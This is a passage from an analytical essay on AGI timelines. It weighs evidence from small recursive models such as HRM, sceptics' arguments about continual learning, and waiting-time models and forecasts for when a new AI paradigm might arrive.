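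Much of the author's confidence came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). HRM has only 27 million parameters. It solved hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes after training on about 1,000 examples of each, and it scored 41% on a set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM did better than some LLMs with thousands of times more parameters.

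HRM has two modules that pass information back and forth, a fast one (L) that handles details and a slow one (H) that is supposed to plan. Each keeps a set of numbers, z_L and z_H, as its working notes on the puzzle x. The program repeats two updates:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times in a row

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

After a few rounds, the model produces a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it repeats the same steps from where it left off. The working notes change throughout, but the weights inside f_L and f_H stay fixed. Both modules are small transformers, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows, although testingthewaters presented HRM as an alternative to LLMs.

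### What happened when ARC Prize swapped in a transformer

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on puzzles its developers had never seen. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the testers considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which they didn't consider meaningful progress.

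They then replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The brain-inspired two-speed design contributed little. When they replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computing power, which might explain some of the remaining gap.

The outer loop, in which the model revises its own draft, mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than one trained without revision.

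The analysis also showed how far HRM was from learning on the job. HRM doesn't receive a puzzle's example pairs as input when it answers. Instead, the developers give each puzzle an ID number and train the model on the examples until its weights associate that ID with the right transformation, so HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose ID wasn't in its training data. Most of its score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, and left out the other 560 training puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with the original 41%. This training was legitimate, because it didn't include the test answers.

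In the comments on the forecast, testingthewaters lowered their estimate of the chance that a new paradigm would rise very rapidly, citing ARC Prize's results and the strong performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 on agent tasks. They still thought this line of research could produce something unexpected. Others had been sceptical from the start. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released before Feb 2026?* (2025), a play-money prediction market on a narrower version of the forecast, stood at 12% soon after the post and later at 9%.

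### Later recursive models and the missed deadline

Small models of this kind did keep improving at puzzles. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that repeatedly revises its answer. This Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the ARC Prize 2025 competition. Its better results with a simpler model are further evidence that the brain-inspired hierarchy wasn't responsible for HRM's success.

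The new model had some of the same limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the puzzle's ID with a blank or random one. Voting among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points to its score, and it reached most of its final accuracy on the first pass. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports better results for repetition on grid puzzles. HRM and two other kinds of recurrent transformer kept correcting mistakes over 16 steps, while a plain transformer made hardly any progress. So repetition probably helps on some problems, but HRM isn't the only design that benefits from it.

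None of these models could hold a conversation. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review from 2 January 2026, marked the testingthewaters forecast as false a month before its deadline. No model that met the four conditions seems to have appeared by the deadline.

The closest attempt came in May 2026, when Sapient did roughly what testingthewaters had expected and adapted HRM to language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500. The paper reports that the model is competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and took 96 to 432 times less computing power to train. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

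This result is relevant to whether only giant companies can train useful language models, but it provides limited support for the forecast. HRM-Text doesn't learn during use, and it can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, far short of an unlimited context. Some of its training data was synthetic answers, including answers from reasoning models with the reasoning removed. The estimated savings don't include the computing power used to produce those answers.

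The new architecture also accounts for only part of the improvement. With the same amount of computing power, an ordinary transformer of the same size scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each question as a whole, raised this to 53.2%. Switching to HRM added another 7.6 points. Not every small design has scaled up, either. The Tiny Recursive Model's approach became unstable at 1 billion parameters, at least when Wang and colleagues cut the number of repetitions to keep the amount of computation about the same.

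HRM's history so far fits Greenblatt's expectations better than Byrnes's. A weak version came first, its developers combined it with transformers and with data from other models, and it improved in steps that outsiders could measure. Byrnes could fairly answer that HRM is not the algorithm he had in mind. It changes how a network arrives at an answer, but people still train it on a fixed dataset and then stop.

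### Who is trying to build a different learner

Other researchers want to replace that way of learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed of Oak Lab are trying to build an agent that learns continually from its own experience, without a separate training phase. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik have proposed a system that combines learning by observation with learning by action, and has a third component to decide when to use each. So far it is only a design. Neither group seems to have shown a learner that competes with LLMs at general intellectual work.

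Greenblatt would expect an early success from such a group to be expensive, partial and visible well before it led to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks the lack of impressive results is very weak evidence of how close anyone is to succeeding.

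## The case that the missing pieces will take many years

Other people who doubt LLMs take the lack of results from new learning algorithms more seriously than Byrnes does. They think researchers don't yet know what LLMs are missing, and that finding out usually takes a long time.

Their dates vary widely. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, expects the missing step in the 2030s. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated Demski, has given a median of about 2075. Even the middle of that range would once have counted as early. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalls when people argued over whether AGI might arrive within a couple of decades.

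### What a person brings to the same performance

Tsvi thinks people overestimate LLMs because they judge them as they would judge a person. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, uses the example of category theory, a branch of mathematics about what very different structures have in common. If a person explains one of its concepts correctly, a listener can safely assume that the person will probably recognise the concept in an unfamiliar problem and can guess which facts still hold without one of its properties. Tsvi thinks this inference fails for LLMs, because an LLM trained on enough text can give the explanation without understanding the concept. Demski found no flaws in an LLM's textbook explanations of category theory, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply them in a slightly new way.

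Suppose the person and the LLM both get a proof wrong, and a mathematician shows each of them the error. The person can find and repair the misunderstanding that caused it, which will help with many later problems. An LLM with a memory can store the correction and avoid repeating that mistake. But if it never had a concept to repair, the feedback will help it less than it helped the person.

Tsvi argues that people imagine how much feedback would help them and then assume it would help an LLM as much. He makes the same objection to memory, continual learning and networks that modify their own weights, each of which people have called the one thing AGI still needs. He expects that even an LLM trained continually with something like today's methods would be slow to form new concepts and rework old ones. If he is right, a company could make the shallow change many people are waiting for and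 end up with a model that mostly collects corrections.

He also thinks the missing machinery is hard to build. Evolution selected on whole lives, so it could favour a genetic change that took twenty years to improve a mind, whereas AI researchers mostly test their methods on short tasks with clear scores. A model can't easily learn the machinery from text either, because mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts. Tsvi thinks most researchers never have an idea of the kind AGI needs. In the 2025 debate, he gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

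He named three things that LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up by themselves with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science by themselves;
- match the LLMs of the time after training on 300 times less data.

The most striking results since then have come from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects. OpenAI warns that the results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors.

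Even with that warning, this is far beyond the failures Demski described, and it weakens any claim that AI can only restate its textbooks. But Tsvi's first prediction was about concepts, and a proof can succeed by combining known tools extremely well. Demski expected that a model that kept improving at proofs would eventually have to invent new abstractions. Mathematicians will need time to find out whether these manuscripts contain new abstractions they want to use.

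### Ruthenis's bear case

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He expected models to keep getting better, but in ways that would look less and less like gains in general intelligence. Reinforcement learning would make them reliable on certain kinds of task, mostly ones with easily checked results, but they would fail on others. Each new release would manage slightly longer tasks at a steeply rising cost, because the models had never learned a general way to stay on track.

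Ruthenis's main evidence was how much help LLMs needed. In early 2023, programmers tried AutoGPT, a simple harness that let an LLM give itself instructions in a loop. He argued that if LLMs had even the beginnings of real autonomy, AutoGPT would have been enough to bring it out. That seems too strong, since later models might have abilities that the 2023 models lacked.

The prediction about long tasks has held up poorly. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was new when Ruthenis wrote. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond which METR's current tasks can't measure reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a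 prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR staff member found that forecasts about software engineering from mid-January already looked much too conservative a month later. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes a wider change in mood, from a period of scepticism in 2025 to many experts suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

A twelvefold increase in a year is hard to call slight. But METR's tasks come from software and machine learning, where results are relatively easy to check, so they don't test Ruthenis's claim about other kinds of work. He would have predicted Redwood's finding that AI does best on large projects it can easily check.

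ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether models fail in unfamiliar settings. It puts the player in small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context. This counts against Ruthenis's expectation that models would fail outside the environments they had trained in. But the games are short and respond immediately to each action, which is often not true of the tasks in a job.

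Ruthenis thought the missing step might be a completely new approach or just a slight tweak to the LLM architecture. Somebody could stumble on a slight tweak at any time, which is in tension with his forecast of the 2030s. When a reader asked about this, he said his guess of 5 to 15 years was a rough estimate based on how many new ideas seemed to be missing and how big they were.

The two views can fit together, because a small change may be hard to find among thousands that look equally promising. But Ruthenis also expected disaster within a year of the discovery, so the tweak would have to be extremely powerful as well as small and hard to find, a combination one critic doubted. The transformer combined several earlier inventions, and more recently, researchers cut the training time of a small language model 15-fold through 21 separate improvements. If progress continues like that, one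 slight tweak will probably bring only a modest gain.

### Patel's saxophone students

Patel's doubts came from trying to use LLMs at work. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools for jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they did not get better with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what audiences liked and thinking about how to improve. A model might pick up his style partway through an essay, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

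He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one plays until the first mistake, then leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next. Nobody will learn to play from reading the instructions, however good they become.

Greenblatt replied that people mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree and thought both were improving. He also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix the problems Patel had with his podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made this easy. Trajectory's platform now offers something similar to businesses, so part of the problem Patel described was a lack of suitable products.

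In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying suppliers to build training environments that taught models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

The spending is limited evidence, because a company might pay for Excel training to win customers this year even if it expected the training to be obsolete in three years. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of having every copy learn them. His argument is stronger for tasks specific to one workplace. A biologist he met at a dinner had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies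 that it isn't worth building a training programme for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

It is too early to check most of his forecasts. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. In December he thought companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that a human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. Trajectory's retraining looks like an early version of continual learning, although it comes from a small start-up.

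The year's big results don't weaken Patel's case much, because a model can prove a theorem or finish a 12-hour coding task without being any better at its job the next day. ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning within a session, but Patel had already accepted that LLMs can do some of that.

### Data efficiency and missed forecasts

Some sceptics are far more confident than Patel. One put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, largely because LLMs need so many examples to learn what a person can pick up from one or two. The sceptic argued that work keeps producing situations that nobody has examples of, and that a slow learner can't handle them, however much its training covers. Self-driving cars were the sceptic's example, since they still worked only in limited areas and with human support after years of data collection. A critic replied that Waymo had published evidence that its cars were safer than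 human drivers. If so, enough engineering can make up for slow learning in at least part of one job.

Tsvi later restated his prediction about data in terms of books. He doubts that an LLM could match the leading models of 2025 if it trained on only ten times as much text as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. If that person reads 50 books a year for 30 years, at 130,000 tokens a book, the LLM would train on about 2 billion tokens. The closest attempt mentioned in the debate was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The models reached the level of GPT-2, from 2019. Demski took this as a sign that companies could make LLMs much more efficient if they tried, while Tsvi considered the result a much worse model.

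None of the 2026 results settles this, because a model can score highly however many examples it needed. But they do weaken the inference that a system that needs far more data can't do difficult intellectual work. Greenblatt expects companies to get around the inefficiency by building many practice environments and by training a model once and then running many copies of it. He also thinks closing the gap would have enormous consequences. He expected training runs to reach 10^27 operations soon, over 3,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime. A system that learned as much from each operation as a person does would end up vastly superhuman.

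The same sceptic pointed to failed predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Car companies long ago promised driverless cars. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

All of these forecasts missed their dates, some by more than others. Radiologists were still in demand nine years after Hinton's forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That is one company's count of its own code, but it suggests Amodei was more wrong about the date than about the direction.

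Sceptics have been wrong too. This sceptic saw no reason to expect rapid improvement on agent tasks, and said it would count as a novel idea if a model could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs from it. Within about a year, models had improved rapidly on METR's tasks and OpenAI had published its manuscripts. Past failed predictions are a good reason to distrust narrow predictions from either side, but they don't show that AGI is far away.

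### From "not enough" to "far away"

If LLMs can't become AGI, even with a few shallow changes, researchers will need something else. Finding it could take three years or fifty, depending on how many ideas are missing and how quickly people discover them.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi suggests starting with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a certain number of events to happen at a steady average rate. If k ideas are missing, and researchers find them one after another at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of finding them all within t years is

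P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) Σ (λt)ⁿ / n!, with the sum running from n = 0 to k − 1

The table uses invented values for k and λ.

| Ideas missing | Average time per idea | All found within 5 years | All found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 10 years | 39% | 63% |
| 3 | 2 years | 46% | 88% |
| 3 | 10 years | 1% | 8% |

Every row is based on the assumption that today's methods are not enough, yet the chance of success within five years ranges from 1% to 92%. Two years per idea is about the rate of major changes in LLM training that Demski counted. Ten years per idea is closer to the rate of the rare insights that Tsvi has in mind.

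In his main argument in the debate, Tsvi tries not to rely on a rate. He says that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that people already have most of them. He concludes that we should be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, and so should spread the probability over many years. In his earlier essay, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that.

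But Tsvi's low numbers depend on his belief that these ideas come slowly, not on uncertainty alone. Someone with no idea which row of the table was right could give all four equal weight, and would get about a 45% chance within five years.

The sceptic who gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032 also had to believe that no new paradigm could go from conception to AGI in seven years. Byrnes objected that AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test in 2018, but LLMs could pass almost any written exam seven years later. The sceptic answered that AGI still hadn't arrived in those seven years.

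Patel argues that even ideas that look simple afterwards take a long time to get working. His example is training models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out about 18 months after GPT-4, which suggests that the idea was hard to get working but didn't take decades. Like Demski, Patel expects the rapid growth of training runs to end, and he thinks this will happen by about 2030. After that, most progress would have to come from new ideas.

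Research could also speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that automated coding and experiments could compress 5 to 15 years of research on continual learning into 1 to 3. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. The mathematics results make this somewhat less implausible, since they suggest that a system can do hard research without learning on the job. Tsvi thinks AI is unlikely to speed up the research that matters by much more than a factor of two. If three ideas are missing and each would otherwise take ten years on average, doubling the pace raises the chance of finding them all within a decade from 8% to 32%. The fivefold speedup Kokotajlo describes would raise it to 88%.

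## How often new paradigms arrive, how fast they spread, and what forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on whether a missing idea takes two years to find or ten. In his Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how soon to expect another major landmark, using the dates of past ones on the way to LLMs instead of guessing.

### Alexander's waiting times

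Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about that long again. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it for cases of true ignorance. Forecasters can do better than this rule for an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it, but nobody has a comparable model of how researchers discover paradigms.

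He gives only the results, but a short argument leads to the same numbers. Suppose the last landmark arrived a years ago and the next will arrive T years from now. The share of the gap that has already passed is a/(a + T). If today is no more likely to be early in the gap than late, that share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years exactly when the share is smaller than a/(a + t), so

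P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

The median wait is therefore a years, with a 25% chance of a wait shorter than a/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a median of nine years and a 25th percentile of three. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of a little over five. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs one more change of either size should still see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. Many people who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will take about that long.

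The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one the size of deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander stresses the short waits because he is answering people who treat the need for a new paradigm as a reason not to worry yet.

He thinks the wait is probably shorter than Lindy's Law suggests. The easiest discoveries may be gone, but the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and he says such growth usually keeps the time between advances about constant. That may be right, but it fits badly with Lindy's Law, under which nine years without a landmark suggest a long wait ahead. If advances arrive at a constant average rate, as in Tsvi's calculation, those nine years don't change the expected wait. For a single advance, Tsvi's formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−λt).

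Alexander's list has three landmarks in the 16 years after 2010: the transformer, RLHF, and chain of thought. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 43%. But RLHF and chain of thought were shallow changes, and counting only the transformer lowers the chance to 17%.

### Which events to count

| Formula | Landmarks counted | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
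| Lindy's Law | Chain of thought, 2 years ago | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Lindy's Law | Transformer, 9 years ago | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Lindy's Law | Deep learning, 16 years ago | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Constant rate | Three in 16 years | 43% | 61% | 85% |
| Constant rate | Transformer only, one in 16 years | 17% | 27% | 46% |
| Constant rate | Deep learning and transformer, two in 59 years | 10% | 16% | 29% |

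The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of events. For the transformer, the two formulas give 25% and 17% within three years. Across the whole table, where every row uses dates from the same list, the three-year figure ranges from 10% to 60%.

Even after deciding which events to count, a forecaster has very little data. If one transformer-sized landmark arrived in 16 years, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends from about one every 600 years to one every three years.

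Alexander also drew up the list in hindsight, as a history of how LLMs came about. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although in 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the method deep learning depends on to work out how to change each weight. Adding backpropagation to the last row of the table raises the three-year figure from 10% to 14%. Dhar counts four paradigms since the mid-1960s, or three changes in about 60 years, which also gives 14%.

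Hindsight also makes the current gap between paradigms hard to measure. People call the transformer a landmark because of what it could do once companies had scaled it up. Someone may already have published an equally large advance that no company has scaled up yet. If so, the current gap is shorter than it looks, and the wait that matters is for a company to try the idea.

All of these figures are chances that a landmark arrives. The chance that it arrives and leads to AGI is

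P(arrives) × P(is enough, if it arrives)

Someone who thinks a transformer-sized advance has a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, and a 40% chance of being enough for AGI if it does, should put the chance of both at 10%, before allowing any time to build the system. There is little historical evidence for estimating the 40%, because every landmark on Alexander's list was a success, yet AGI still needed something more after each one.

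### A few large gains or many small ones

Researchers can try to measure how much each change contributed instead of choosing landmarks by hand. They usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computation is needed to reach the same performance, so a method that needs a tenth as much counts as a tenfold gain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models improved by a factor of 22,000 on this measure between 2012 and 2023. If hundreds of small improvements produced that gain, paradigm changes matter less than Alexander's list implies.

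Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take this view in *From AGI to ASI*. They attribute most of the gains to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. For support they cite *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to save computation, from data selection to running the finished model. The survey is good evidence that there are many methods, but it doesn't establish how much each one contributed. It also repeats an earlier finding that transformers tend to outperform LSTMs, the networks they replaced, as both get larger.

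Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Reversing most changes increased the computation by less than a factor of two. Reversing all of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, increased it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

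They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to the amount of training computation typical in 2023, switching to transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352.

A second change came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers corrected the rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger network and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed another factor of 3.7, if developers had been following the old rule until then. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

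The extrapolation is the weak point. Their largest network had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the trend lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A small error in the slope would greatly change the 352 figure. But the basic finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

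*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this finding into an extreme but useful model:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, T is the computing power used for training, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until companies have more computing power. The same appendix gives another possible reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and wanted such methods. With a fixed budget, they might have found different ones.

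Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains most of it. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested this on small models by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they report that better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

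This result conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment left out the largest change they found. Together, the two results suggest that one architecture change brought a very large gain and that most later gains came from better data, at least for small models. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text along with the good.

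Someone who looks only at the overall rate of progress could miss this. Epoch AI puts the current rate at around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, and thinks data and scale-dependent changes both play a large part. Published estimates often agree more closely than that range suggests, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of costs halving every six to eight months describe different things. Two are for training and the third is for running a finished model.

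A smooth trend can continue even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with one fixed improvement. Their efficiency would rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

This evidence favours Alexander's focus on rare, large advances when estimating waiting times, but it doesn't settle how many to count. One large change in 11 years would imply a 24% chance of another within three years, and two would imply a 42% chance. The second change was a corrected ratio, which few people would call a new paradigm.

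### From invention to use

ChatGPT came out in 2022, five years after the transformer. Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have caught up while using less computing power for training, as Epoch AI notes. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after general pretraining, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, had started to require more computation than pretraining itself.

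Alexander expects the next paradigm to spread quickly because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and won't have to do that again. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he thinks any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train networks the size of a human brain.

He is right about a large part of the delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. An inventor in 2030 wouldn't have to wait for a thousandfold increase to find out what the method could do.

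But companies were also waiting for other advances. ChatGPT depended on RLHF, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. Developers also had to learn how to scale transformers. The scaling rule that DeepMind corrected in 2022 was only two years old, and Gundlach and colleagues think learning to scale another architecture might take similar effort. Patel and Han add that much model research went into making large amounts of computing power usable at all. As networks and clusters grew, training became unstable, memory ran out, and runs became too slow. Owning a data centre doesn't solve these problems for a type of network that nobody has trained at that size.

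Companies must also decide which proposal to test at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may show only modest gains in a small test, and could even do worse than existing methods until someone scales it up. To find out whether a method improves with scale, a company would have to take computing power away from LLMs that are still improving.

Reasoning models avoided most of these difficulties because they were adaptations of networks that companies already knew how to train. Continual learning would probably spread in a similar way if it came as an addition to LLMs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that such an addition may be closer than most people assume. A deep change would take longer to spread, though probably less than five years. Alexander's 25th percentile for a transformer-sized advance is 2029. If a deep change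 arrived then, its first major use would come in 2030 after a one-year delay, or in 2034 if it took as long as the transformer did.

### When companies would look for a new paradigm

The waiting-time formulas leave out how hard people are looking for a new paradigm. Alexander thinks leading AI companies won't risk one while more computing power still improves LLMs. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals. He expects one of these to work and progress to continue from where it left off. He therefore thinks extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI, even if LLMs never reach AGI.

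This is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If a suitable proposal is always available, the wait after LLMs stall should be a few months, but with a median wait of nine years, progress could stall for a long time. He could say that the ideas exist and only the demand is missing, but then the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how hard paradigms are to find. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also doubted that the companies are holding back, arguing that they are racing to build AGI and have every reason to try all available approaches.

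Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts to come mostly when the current approach reaches its limits. They report a fairly broad consensus that this approach, which produces a model with frozen weights, won't be enough for AGI. The missing capabilities include nearly unlimited context, continual learning, and reliable decision-making in interactive environments. They think AGI will need some of these, which they call "evolutions" of the current paradigm because large research communities are already working on them with leading models.

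They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or way of optimising a network. Their examples include networks whose units communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do, and pretraining based on reinforcement learning. They consider it "near impossible" to predict such shifts or their effects. Some might mainly save energy or data, which is another reason not to assume that the next big advance will be the missing piece of AGI.

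They draw the line between evolution and shift differently from Alexander. They discuss Mamba among the evolutions, although it drops the transformer's method of comparing every token with every earlier one. On Alexander's tree, such a system would branch off before the transformer. So their claim that AGI needs evolutions doesn't mean that AGI will run on transformers.

The distinction is still useful for forecasting. Researchers frequently publish continual learning methods, so forecasters can track how well these methods work and update their predictions every few months. They need the waiting-time formulas mainly for ideas that nobody can foresee.

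### Forecasts of AGI

Most well-known forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive, but not how. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) has some of the latest dates. Its definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's experts would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, expects it in 2047.

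Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates for different definitions. In late July 2026, it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A weakly general system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A general system must pass a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

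Anthropic's forecast is the earliest. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 submission to the US government, which expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The post's author was sceptical. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, bases part of its forecast on METR's time horizons, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that these double every 4 to 4.5 months. That figure measures how fast AI is improving at METR's tasks, but doesn't separate progress due to scale from progress due to new methods.

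None of these forecasts gives the chance of a paradigm change. Two people could both expect AGI in 2032, one because they expect LLMs to reach it and the other because they expect something to replace LLMs. The definitions of AGI also differ in how much learning they require. A frozen model with a good harness might pass either Metaculus test. It would have more trouble outperforming excellent professionals in every office job, since many of these jobs take years to learn, which may be one reason the Institute's dates are later.

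If AGI needs exactly one more transformer-sized advance, Lindy's Law puts the median arrival of that advance in 2035. Someone who accepts that date but expects AGI around 2050 is probably either allowing many years to develop the new method or assuming that AGI needs a bigger advance, or more than one.

### Forecasts of continual learning

Only a few forecasts concern the method itself, and most come from individuals. The blogger testingthewaters predicted a small new language model, but the deadline passed without one. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a survey of AI safety researchers on how continual learning would develop, and collects forecasts by other experts. The surveyors also asked whether respondents agreed with arguments from the surveyors' own series of posts, and safety researchers aren't a cross-section of the field, so the survey is a better guide to their opinions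 than to dates.

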